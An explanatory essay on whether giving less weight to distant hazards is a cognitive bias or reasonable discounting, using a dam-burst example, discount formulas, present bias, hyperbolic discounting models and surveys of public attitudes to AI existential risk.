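# Is caring less about distant hazards a bias or reasonable discounting?

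## What it means to discount a distant hazard

Most people worry less about a danger the further off it seems. Psychologists have mostly studied how distance affects people's feelings about a danger, and economists how much weight people give to later events. Philosophers have asked whether caring less is justified. Some people in each field consider it an error of judgement. Others defend it because a distant harm may never happen, there may be little to do about it yet, better remedies may turn up, and other people need help today. The same disagreement appears in debates about climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence, where critics accuse the public and many experts of complacency. Here, "complacency" means only low concern or little action about a hazard, whether or not that is a mistake.

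Suppose an engineer tells a man who lives below a dam that it has a one in ten chance of bursting next year, and that a burst would kill a thousand people in the town. The man is alarmed. He calls the council, looks up house prices on higher ground and sleeps badly. If the engineer had given the same odds and death toll for a year two decades away, the man would have shrugged and carried on as usual.

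We can't easily tell whether he has made a mistake without knowing why he shrugged. He may think somebody will have repaired the dam by then, or that the town has more urgent uses for its money. He may doubt that an engineer can know anything about a dam twenty years ahead, or twenty years may simply feel like a long way off.

### Concern, judgement and action

Concern is the feeling of worry about a hazard. A probability judgement is how likely a person thinks the hazard is. Action is whatever the person does about it. People confuse these in everyday talk, but one can change without the others. The man below the dam worries far less than he did, though if he believes the engineer, he gives the hazard the same probability as before.

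*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviews evidence that fear grows as a bad event approaches, even when people's estimates of its likelihood and severity stay the same. In one study it describes, Breznitz told volunteers that they would get a strong electric shock in three, six or twelve minutes. The twelve-minute group had a lower average heart rate than the other two. Fear also tracks probability poorly. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a loss of $20, and the answers rose from $1 at a 1% chance of the loss to $18 at a 99% chance. For a brief, painful shock, the answers rose only from $7 to $10 over the same range. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which looks much the same at any odds.

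Survey evidence complicates this. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2002) reports that people's worry about a range of risks depended largely on how probable they thought them, and that worry in turn explained most of the differences in how much they wanted done about them. The two findings can both be right, because the odds an experimenter announces can differ from the chance a person privately believes. Worry may also raise that private estimate as well as follow from it, since feelings and judgements influence each other. So a person's low worry is weak evidence that they think a danger unlikely, and it is better to ask them.

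Inferring action from concern is no more reliable. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people who feel no alarm about a hazard take no precautions against it, and that global warming raises little alarm because it is slow, abstract and statistical. She added that worry may be necessary but not sufficient for suitable action. Worry seems unnecessary for routine precautions, since many people insure their houses by direct debit without thinking about fire. The survey of priorities also measured only the desire for action, which takes less effort than acting.

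Some survey questions about AI cover all of this at once. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. It defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures total 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least about 19% must have agreed with both statements.

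That need not be a contradiction. A respondent might think that specialists should work on a problem that everyone else can ignore for now, or might have been thinking of catastrophes caused by systems well short of AGI. "Worth worrying about" could also refer to a feeling, a probability or a use of time, and we can't tell from the answers which one respondents meant. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and the answers date from early 2025 at the latest, so the percentages matter less here than the ambiguous wording.

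It helps to ask people separately how likely a hazard is and how much priority it deserves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. The survey asked separately about the probability of that outcome, confidence in the estimate, and priority. The median probability, assuming unimpeded AI development, rose from 50% to 70% over the event. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Since half the audience put the risk at 70% or lower, most of that half must also have agreed, so people did not need one of the higher estimates to want something done. People who attend an evening talk on AI catastrophe are not a representative sample of the public.

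### Distance and discounting

Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far removed from oneself an event feels. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), which links remoteness to abstract thinking, measures this distance from the self, here and now, along four dimensions: time, space, social distance and hypotheticality. *Climate Change From a Distance* describes them more plainly as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. A dam burst can feel distant because it is twenty years away, is in another country, threatens strangers, or seems unlikely to happen.

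The last dimension is easy to confuse with probability, but a man can accept the engineer's estimate of a one-in-ten chance and still find the flood unreal. People's sense of one kind of distance also affects their sense of the others, so a late date may make an event feel less likely without any evidence that it is. The debate over bias and reasonable discounting is mainly about distance in time, and the other dimensions matter to it chiefly because they interact with distance in time.

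Discounting belongs to decisions, where psychological distance belongs to feelings. To discount a later outcome is to give it less weight in a decision, for whatever reason. Economists express the weight as a discount factor, D, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the later outcome with the same outcome now. If a person would as soon have 100 widgets today as 120 in a year, the discount rate is 20% a year and the factor for one year is 1/1.20, or about 0.83. At a constant annual rate r, the factor for an outcome t years away is

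D = 1 / (1 + r)^t

so that small rates bite hard over long periods. At 3.5% a year, an outcome twenty years off has about half the weight of the same outcome today.

The phrase "for whatever reason" hides most of the dispute. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, separated two ideas that economists had long allowed to merge. Time discounting, in their usage, covers "any reason for caring less about a future consequence", including doubt that it will arrive and the expectation that one's tastes will change. Time preference is much narrower: it is the preference for having a benefit sooner, as such. In its strict form, pure time preference, a person gives a harm less weight only because it comes later, with its probability and size unchanged. (Whether anyone may do that with other people's lives is a moral question of its own.)

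Both ideas are old. Frederick and colleagues trace the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 observed that sailors and soldiers spend freely. They have a reason to, because their lives are uncertain and they may not survive to enjoy what they save. Rae also described the pull of immediate pleasure, which does not depend on the odds of surviving to enjoy a later one. By 1920 Arthur Pigou was treating the preference for the present as a mistake, which he blamed on a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are.

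Behaviour alone seldom reveals which of these is at work. In 1989 Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil asked people to imagine that a "financially solid" public institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds, and to name the later sum they would value as much as payment now. The answers implied discount rates of 9% to 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues point out reasons other than impatience for such high rates. The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, may have doubted that an institute short of funds would pay, could have earned interest on money in hand, and may have expected to be richer later and so to need the money less. Without these factors, the answers might show no pure time preference. Likewise, the man below the dam is discounting in the broad sense when he shrugs, but he may have no time preference.

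### What acting now is worth

To sort the possible reasons, it helps to write down what acting now would achieve. Suppose the council could reinforce one stretch of the dam this year. The value of doing so is

V = p × H × e × D − C

Here p is the chance that the harm happens, and H is its size. The share of the harm that work done now would remove, and that later work would not, is e. D is the discount factor, the weight given to the harm because of its date. C is the opportunity cost, the good that the same money and labour would have done in their best alternative use. If V is above zero, the work is worth doing now.

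Each reason for giving a distant hazard less weight must go into only one term, or it is counted twice. Doubt about whether the dam will burst belongs in p, and a person who has already lowered p because of that doubt should not lower D for the same reason.

Let p be 0.1 and H be 1,000 deaths. Reinforcing the stretch of wall would remove a twentieth of the harm, so e is 0.05. Count a death in twenty years exactly like a death today, so that D is 1. The same money spent at the town's hospital would save three lives, so C is 3. The expected toll is 100 deaths, the work prevents 5 of them, and V is 5 − 3 = 2. The council should build, though not by a wide margin. Changing any one of four terms by a factor of two reverses the verdict:

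| Change to the example | p × H × e × D | C | V | Who argues for such a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| p falls to 0.05 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Those who stress uncertainty |
| e falls to 0.025 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Those who would wait for better remedies |
| D falls to 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Those who give later harm less weight |
| C rises to 6 | 5 | 6 | −1 | Those who put present harms first |

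The defence from uncertainty concerns p. Forecasts grow less reliable with distance, and many predicted disasters never arrive, but a less reliable forecast can err in either direction, so the hazard is not automatically less likely. The defence from waiting concerns e. If engineers in 2040 will understand the dam better and have better materials, they may remove most of the danger, and the early work then adds little. A person who gives later harm less weight because it is later, or because later people will be better off, is lowering D. The claim of present harms raises C, because the hospital is full now, and leaves the product unchanged. None of these defences needs to change H, so a defender can agree that the flood would be as bad as the engineer fears.

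These defences can also be combined. Cutting p, e and D by 16% each lowers the benefit from 5 to about 2.96, just under the cost, though no single cut would have changed the answer. Someone who finds each defence only mildly persuasive may therefore still have a decent case for doing nothing this year.

A large enough harm changes that. With H at 10,000 and the rest as before, the benefit is 50 against a cost of 3, and halving any one term leaves the benefit at 25. The benefit would have to shrink by a factor of nearly seventeen to bring V down to zero. This is why the size of the feared catastrophe matters so much in arguments about AI, and why a defender of delay there usually needs more than a modest doubt. The formula treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to its average, and some people will object to that.

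The formula also shows that the man below the dam could be consistent. Suppose he discounts deaths at 3.5% a year. Reinforcing the wall is then worth about 1.8 lives, net of the cost, if the burst would come next year, and about −0.5 if it would come in twenty years. He should therefore want the work done only against the earlier burst, even though the odds and the death toll are the same in both cases.

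But the formula has no term for how near the flood feels. If the man is unconcerned because of p, he should start to worry when an inspector finds a crack. If he is unconcerned because of e, he should start to worry when he learns that the repair takes eighteen years. If he is unconcerned because the flood feels distant, he may stay that way after both pieces of news and then worry when he sees a photograph of a drowned street, even though he learns nothing new from it. Feelings do affect people in this way. In an experiment by Welch that Loewenstein and colleagues report, students could earn $1 by telling a joke to their class the following week. A third agreed, compared with 6% of those who had first watched two minutes of *The Shining*. The film had no bearing on the joke, the dollar or the class, though the groups were small, with about thirty students each.

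The feeling itself is not necessarily an error. Loewenstein and colleagues consider it highly adaptive for fear to rise as a danger gets nearer, since an animal that feared remote dangers as much as immediate ones would not have survived long among predators. The feeling can also lead to the right answer. If the true chance of a burst is one in twenty, the reinforcement is not worth its cost, and the man who shrugs is right about the dam. But he might also have shrugged if the chance were one in two, when the work would have been worth 22 lives.

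## The case that distance distorts judgement

People who call the neglect of distant hazards a mistake have usually blamed a poor imagination or a weak will. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian economist writing in the 1880s and one of the founders of this view, blamed both. He held that people form an incomplete picture of what they will want later, that the picture gets sketchier the further ahead they look, and that some future wants never occur to them at all. He also thought that a person may know he will regret a choice and make it anyway. But like Rae, he counted the shortness and uncertainty of life among the causes too, so he did not think all neglect of the future was an error.

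Pigou made the simpler accusation that the telescope through which we see the future is "defective". He argued that a pleasure ten years off will be as large when it comes as the same pleasure today, and only looks smaller from here. As proof, he pointed out that past pleasures shrink in the same way. Uncertainty can't explain that, because the past is certain. But people also can't change the past, which gives them another reason not to dwell on it, so the comparison is weak evidence for his claim.

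If the man below the dam has a bad telescope, he puts the wrong H into the formula. Suppose a thousand deaths twenty years away weigh on him like four hundred. He calculates the benefit of reinforcing the wall as 0.1 × 400 × 0.05 = 2 lives, fewer than the 3 the hospital could save, so he leaves the wall alone. His only mistake is the value of H, and he would want to know about it. He trusts the engineer's odds and has no objection to saving people in twenty years' time.

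### How distant things lose their detail

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory is the main modern account of why people picture distant things less vividly. "Construal" is psychologists' word for the way a person pictures something. The theory starts from the fact that people directly experience only what is happening to them here and now, and have to construct everything else in their heads. They usually have plenty of detail for close things but little for remote ones, and much of what they might fill in would turn out wrong, so they keep the gist and drop the rest. This becomes a habit, and people then think in outline about distant things even when they have the details.

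In one experiment, people imagined helping a friend move into a flat. If the flat was 3,000 miles away, they preferred to describe locking up as "securing the house" rather than "putting a key in the lock". In another, students said how many hours they would spend on activities such as studying and exercise. They recognised that time spent on one activity would leave less for the others when they planned the coming week, but planned a week some months away as if they had unlimited time.

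The theory predicts complacency about distant hazards only when combined with the evidence on fear that Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed. If people fear what they can picture, and they picture distant things only in outline, then a distant flood will frighten them less than a near one of the same size and probability.

But thinking about something in outline can also make it matter more to us. "Learning to speak French" sounds more attractive than "conjugating *avoir*", so the plan may look better from a distance than it does once the studying begins. Human extinction sounds about as bad as anything can in outline, while the work of preventing it is mostly audits and committee meetings. A person who thinks in outline might therefore strongly support prevention while the work is far off and lose interest once it starts.

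### Always next year

A defect of will can produce the same pattern. Suppose a man can pay 10 now to avoid a loss of 15 next year. He has what economists call present bias. He gives full weight to anything that happens now and a weight of 0.6 to anything that happens later, whether next year or in thirty years. Today he compares 10 with 0.6 × 15 = 9, so he keeps his money.

If he is asked instead about making the same payment in ten years, to avoid the same loss a year later, he favours it. Both the payment and the loss are now in the future, so he compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.6 × 15 = 9. But when the payment comes due, he again compares 10 with 9 and decides against it. The same thing happens every year, so he keeps planning to take the precaution the following year and never does.

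Discounting at a steady rate doesn't make people reverse their plans, even when the rate is high, though a high rate may be selfish or short-sighted. Someone who discounts at 20% a year will pay a cost of 10 today for a benefit with a present value of 12.5. If the same choice is ten years away, both values shrink by the same factor, to about 1.6 and 2.0, so he still intends to pay.

Present bias gives critics a stronger case than Pigou had, because no outsider has to decide how much next year ought to matter. The man made a plan by his own lights and then broke it. (A reversal can have innocent causes, such as doubt about whether a promise will hold, so one broken plan does not convict anybody.)

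But present bias explains less about distant hazards than critics tend to assume. With a weight of 0.6 on the future, the man puts off the payment only if the loss is between 10 and about 16.7. Above that he pays at once. If the expected loss were a hundred times the cost of avoiding it, his weight on the future would have to fall below 0.01 before he put off paying. So present bias would have to be very extreme to make the public ignore a large and easily reduced danger. More likely, the public thinks the danger is smaller, or the remedy less effective, than the critics do.

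Present bias also can't explain the man below the dam, who was alarmed by the prospect of a burst next year but unconcerned about one twenty years away. On these numbers, both bursts count as "later" and get the same weight. He would treat them so differently only if the weight kept falling as the delay grew, and the special pull of the present wouldn't explain that decline.

### A machine for making hazards feel close

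If people care less about distant hazards because they picture them only vaguely, a more vivid picture should help. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments whose hypotheses and analyses they had registered in advance. Their system asks participants about their circumstances, and language models use each participant's answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy failure disrupts that person's own life. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, the system suggests a few more words, which they can accept or ignore.

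The first experiment, with 1,007 adults, was about science funding. In the story, the participant can't see a specialist for 14 months because the government has cut the grants that train specialists. One comparison group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new immunotherapy. Another used the same writing system on an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or finding that sounds had turned into colours. The second experiment, with 894 adults, had the same three groups, but the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. The ready-made version was a NATO workshop scenario about the everyday consequences of such an attack.

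Afterwards, participants answered questions about how close the issue felt, such as whether they could imagine it affecting them, and about policy, such as how much the government should spend. The table gives the machine's effects in standard deviations, which express each effect relative to how much people's answers normally vary.

| Topic | Compared with | Gain in felt closeness | Shift in policy attitudes |
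|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security | Ready-made story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The gains in closeness are large and nearly the same for both topics. On a nine-point scale measuring whether people could see effects on their daily lives, those who wrote about the satellite attack averaged 7.9, readers of the NATO scenario averaged 7.0, and people who wrote about something else averaged 6.0.

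Policy attitudes shifted less consistently, moving a good deal on satellites but hardly at all on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science funding experiment, attitudes moved only among people who said they knew little about the subject. This explanation is plausible, though the researchers also changed their attitude questions between the two experiments. If it is right, the machine might change attitudes to AI less now than it would have a few years ago, because AI is constantly in the news.

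Closeness may even have had a drawback. Compared with unrelated writing, the science-funding story's effect on closeness was associated with a 0.33 rise in support, but the rest of the exercise was associated with a 0.23 fall, for a net rise of only 0.10. Some comments suggest this was because people got so caught up in their own medical predicament that they lost sight of science funding as a policy. About one in eight of the complaints came from such people. The researchers measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so this split is only suggestive. Climate change researchers have the same difficulty and still dispute whether psychological distance causes inaction at all.

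The machine may have corrected a bias, but part of what it did was plainly to inform people. Many of those who wrote about satellites said they hadn't realised how much of their day depended on them, and card payments came up often. Someone who learns this finds out that the harm would be bigger than he thought, so he ought to care more. His earlier lack of concern was ignorance, which is not the same as a bias. The larger effects among people who knew little about the topic fit this reading. But the NATO scenario also described the everyday consequences of an attack, and people who wrote their own stories still shifted further than those who read it, so information probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

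The remainder could be correction or persuasion. The researchers chose the 14-month wait themselves, and some participants didn't believe it. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite story, which one participant called "a bit too doomsday to be believable", but attitudes moved most on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel close. Their demonstration, which they did not test on participants, describes a morning when gravity stops working. If six minutes of writing can make that feel close too, feeling close to a danger is not evidence that someone is judging it correctly.

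To tell whether the tool removes a bias or merely persuades, the researchers would have needed to include a hazard that is not worth the money to reduce. Removing a bias should raise support for reinforcing the dam only when the work is worth its cost, whereas persuasion will raise support either way.

The experiments also did not compare a near date with a far one. Both stories take place in the participant's present life, so they made the danger feel more real and more personal. Participants answered straight after writing, and their concern may have faded within days.

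### Which AI dangers move people

Nobody in those experiments wrote about AI risk. On AI risk, critics of complacency have mostly had to rely on surveys, and the one that seems to help them most tested campaign messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages included three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four at a time, fifteen times, and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and reached fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

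The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, so the result suits their strategy. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail.

A ranking of this kind can't show that people are unconcerned, because some theme had to come last. In the polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, similar to the shares concerned about jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). People seem to worry about loss of control when a pollster asks about it, but to be less inclined to sign a petition about it.

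Trippenbach and colleagues explain this in three ways: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Only the third explanation involves psychological distance. People who avoid thinking about death feel, if anything, that the danger is too close, and underestimating exponential growth is a forecasting error. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these mechanisms is at work in the case of AI.

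The ranking also does not follow distance very closely. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, which most people have seen for themselves. The mental-health theme did badly largely because of one message, a short first-person story about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real. That message should have done well if vividness were all that mattered.

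People also seldom name AI as a cause of extinction unless prompted. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. In results weighted to match the population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list of causes, about 17% picked AI, even though respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each instead of three. Some people may find AI a plausible threat only once they see it on a list, and others may think of it but feel silly writing it down.

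A quarter of the British respondents named asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events, a large share given how unlikely these are to wipe out humanity in any given century. This suggests that people named hazards that came readily to mind, perhaps from films, more than hazards they would consider probable on reflection. The result casts doubt on the quality of public judgement, but it is not evidence about distance in time, since the same hundred-year period applied to every hazard.

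Better evidence comes from asking people for their reasons. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers put the statement to 1,101 Americans and sorted the written comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could count under more than one heading:

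| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Where it belongs in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | C |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | p |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Unclear |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | p |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Mostly C |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | p |

A critic could dispute most of these reasons on their merits. People who say that other things matter more are weighing one use of effort against another. The statement's mention of nuclear war may have encouraged this response, since many commenters objected to the comparison.

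A critic looking for the effects of distance should look at the comments under "Not yet", which vary. One respondent recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and remarked that everyone was still here 39 years later. That is an argument about probability, and it has some merit. Another said only that AI might become a serious concern "in a few years". Rethink Priorities noticed that many people seemed to conclude that nobody needs to worry about AI today because it can't cause extinction today. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that there will be time to deal with the danger once it is closer.

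They may well have believed that premise without writing it down. Stated reasons can also be rationalisations, as Rethink Priorities warns. 21.6% of 342 is about 74 people, or 7% of everyone who took the survey. Even if distance distorted the judgement of all of them, most of the disagreement had other causes.

### Separating the date from the odds

In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing distance itself. They told some of their 2,440 American participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date randomly set at 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no forecast. Nearer dates generally did not increase concern about losing jobs, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern but did not change the policies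 people wanted.

Second-hand accounts disagree on how the date affected people's concern. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, reports that nearer dates made people slightly more anxious. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, which dates the survey to March 2024, reports that people were slightly less indifferent when the date was distant. If the study is consistent with both descriptions, the difference is presumably tiny.

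This result is a problem for the view that distance is the main reason people care less about a hazard, because moving the danger from 2060 to 2026 should then have had some visible effect. But UC Merced also reports that the forecasts barely changed people's views about when the job losses would come, so most participants apparently didn't believe the dates. Menon and Zhang therefore showed that announcing a date has little effect, but a date that people believed might have more. Jobs are also a poor subject for this test, because a worker who will retire in 2045 has nothing to fear from automation in 2060 and would not be biased if he ignored it.

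More recent surveys suggest that the public does place some advances in AI further off than specialists do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

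The public's short-range forecast was much closer to the others. In April 2026 the best AI could manage tasks of about an hour and a half at that level of reliability. The median member of the public expected three hours by the end of the year, and the median expert 3.4. Together, the public's median forecasts imply that AI will double the length of its tasks in about eight months, then take roughly another decade to get from three hours to eight. The two medians may come from different people, and some respondents may have expected progress to stall. But the pattern looks like a mistake, perhaps the failure to grasp exponential growth that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. If so, the mistake is in forecasting, and people who make it may be less concerned because they expect powerful AI later. It does not follow that they would be unconcerned about a danger they expected in 2030.

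People also see some developments in AI as near. In a survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises on his blog, 401 members of the public, along with economists and AI specialists, expected substantial advances by 2030. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing his or her job to generative AI within two years.

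That figure suggests a simpler explanation for the success of messages about jobs. A 20% chance over two years is about 11% a year. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, which is about 0.2% a year if spread evenly. On these numbers, people think they are about fifty times more likely to lose their job to AI in the coming year than to die in an AI catastrophe, which would explain why they find the messages about jobs more pressing.

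Critics fairly reply that people would also lose their jobs if humanity went extinct. A 15% chance that everybody dies this century is not a low estimate, and anyone who believes it but feels no concern should be able to explain why. But the most common answer in that survey was about 1%, and people are bad at estimating the probability of events they have never thought about. The surveys also questioned different people, so we can't tell from them how many individuals combine a high probability with little concern.

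Changing people's minds about the odds seems to change their priorities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience raised both its estimate of the risk and the priority it gave that risk. Estimates moved less among people who already knew the subject, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which is roughly how people behave when they learn something. But a talk can supply both arguments and vivid images, so a critic could still attribute the change to the images.

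To separate the effect of distance from that of probability, researchers studying attitudes to AI risk would have to vary only the delay, as Breznitz did with electric shocks. They could tell some participants that AI has a 10% chance of killing a million strangers in 2030, and tell others the same about 2050. They would need to ask what odds each participant actually believed, since many people will adjust the number. They would also have to stipulate that a certain sum spent this year would remove the same share of the harm in both cases, and that later spending would not help. Otherwise the 2050 group could reasonably prefer to wait.

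It would also help to vary the odds by giving some participants 5% instead of 10%. If a twenty-year delay lowered concern as much as halving the probability did, researchers would have a measure of how much the date matters. If concern changed with the odds but not with the date, the claim that distance distorts the public's judgement would fail, at least for hazards that people had accepted as real.

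Even a clear effect of the date would not show why people care less about the later disaster. They may picture it less clearly, or they may deliberately give less weight to deaths in 2050. To help separate these explanations, half of each group should also read a detailed account of the disaster, with no new facts about its likelihood or size. Pigou's diagnosis looks right if the account closes the gap in concern between 2030 and 2050, but if concern rises by the same amount for both dates, the account has only frightened people.

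## The defence from uncertainty

Someone with a vivid imagination and a strong will might still care less about the later flood because he is less sure about it. Defenders of the man below the dam can say that he is as patient as anybody and has two sensible reasons to worry less. Something may prevent the flood within twenty years, such as the town replacing the dam. And an engineer who looks twenty years ahead may be badly wrong about how dangerous the dam will be. Each reason has a mathematical model, and in both models people with no pure time preference behave as though they were impatient.

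### What might happen first

In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou (1998) considered rewards that might never arrive. Suppose somebody promises a man $100 but might die or go bankrupt before paying. The hazard rate is the chance per month that something cancels the promise, given that nothing has done so yet. If the man knows that this rate is a constant λ, the chance that the promise is still good after t months is e^(−λt). If he cares only about the average payoff, he should value a 60% chance of $100 at $60, so the chance that the promise survives serves as his discount factor. That chance shrinks by the same proportion every month, so his discounting is exponential, and exponential discounters don't reverse their plans.

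But people seldom know the rate. Sozou supposed that they spread their belief over all possible rates, treating low ones as likelier than high ones, with an average of k. (Formally, this is an exponential prior with mean k.) The discount factor is then the average chance of survival across all those rates:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

Economists call this curve hyperbolic. It drops quickly at first and then flattens out. The blog post *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains that it flattens because a deal still in place after 80 months was probably safe all along, so it will probably last to 100.

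The curve fits a pattern that the psychologist George Ainslie found in the early 1980s. Many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine. If k is 0.25 a month, the $100 in six months is worth 100/(1 + 0.25 × 6) = $40 today, so someone who discounts along this curve takes the $50. With three months added to both dates, the $50 is worth about $28.60 today and the $100 about $30.80, so the same person prefers to wait. Allowing only for the chance of not being paid can therefore produce the same reversal as present bias.

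Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that he would have learned something if the experimenter came back three months later. The promise still stands after three months, so the rate is probably lower than he feared, and his average estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. The $100, now six months away, is worth about $54 to him, and he still prefers it to the $50 by the same ratio as before. Sozou's model therefore explains why people choose differently at different distances, but not why they abandon their plans. Dasgupta and Maskin write that it "predicts just the opposite", because each month without a mishap gives people more reason to wait.

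There is some evidence that people reason in this way. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, asked 43 students questions such as how likely an open place on a college course was to stay open, given how long it had already been open. Their average answer was 48% for things that had lasted a short time and 53% for things that had lasted a long time. The difference is in the direction Sozou's account predicts, but it is small. In an earlier study, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa's *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* (2007), people's estimates of how likely they were to receive a reward fell hyperbolically as the delay grew. Luhmann and Bixter distrust that result because the participants had been told to think about their earlier valuations of the rewards when judging the probabilities.

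The survey respondent who remarked that AI had failed to destroy humanity in the 39 years since 1984 was making a similar inference. If he had begun with an average estimate of 5% a year, 39 uneventful years would have lowered it to about 1.7%. But this assumes that the rate stays constant, as it roughly might for a dam that holds back much the same river every year. The computers of 1984 could not have destroyed humanity, so the fact that they didn't is little evidence about later ones.

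The model is also awkward for anyone who wants to use it to defend complacency. Suppose a distant harm can be prevented only by an event that has about a 2% chance of happening each year. The table compares a person who knows this rate with one who has only an average estimate of it.

| Years until the harm | Weight if the rate is known to be 2% | Weight if 2% is only the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
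| 20 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

The person who knows less gives the harm slightly more weight at 20 years, about two and a half times as much at 100, and more than fifty times as much at 300. This is because the rate might turn out to be very low, in which case even a distant harm would hardly be discounted. Dasgupta and Maskin note that the economist Martin Weitzman derived the same result in 2001 and used it to argue that governments should apply lower discount rates to the more distant effects of public investments.

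### When the date is uncertain

Sozou's model can't explain broken plans, but Dasgupta and Maskin offer one that can. They begin with a blackbird watching a raspberry bush. The berries will probably ripen on a certain day but might ripen earlier, and a flock of crows may eat them first. A blackberry bush has better fruit, which is expected to ripen later. The bird can watch only one bush at a time.

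Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due in ten days, and the blackberries are worth 15 and due in twenty. Crows have about a 10% chance of stripping a bush on any day. Each crop may also ripen early, with a probability of four percentage points for each day before it is due, so the blackberries have an 80% chance of being early. On the first day, the blackberries are worth about 5.6 to the bird and the raspberries about 4.7, so it watches the blackberries. If eight days pass and nothing has ripened or been eaten, the raspberries are worth about 8.3 and the blackberries 7.5, so the bird should change bushes. Much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and part of that chance has gone. The raspberries have also lost some of their chance of ripening early, but they are due in two days.

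The bird gained by reversing its preference, so it would have been foolish to commit to the blackberries on the first day.

Dasgupta and Maskin show that the same thing can happen with unpleasant tasks, the case that matters for precautions. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax forms on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as the first date approaches they want to put it off. In this model, they might be right to wait, rather than weak-willed as is usually assumed, because a fortnight's delay leaves more time for something to make the job unnecessary, and the risk that the longer job would arrive early has mostly passed. A council that keeps postponing work on a dam could make the same argument if there were a real chance that somebody else would do the work.

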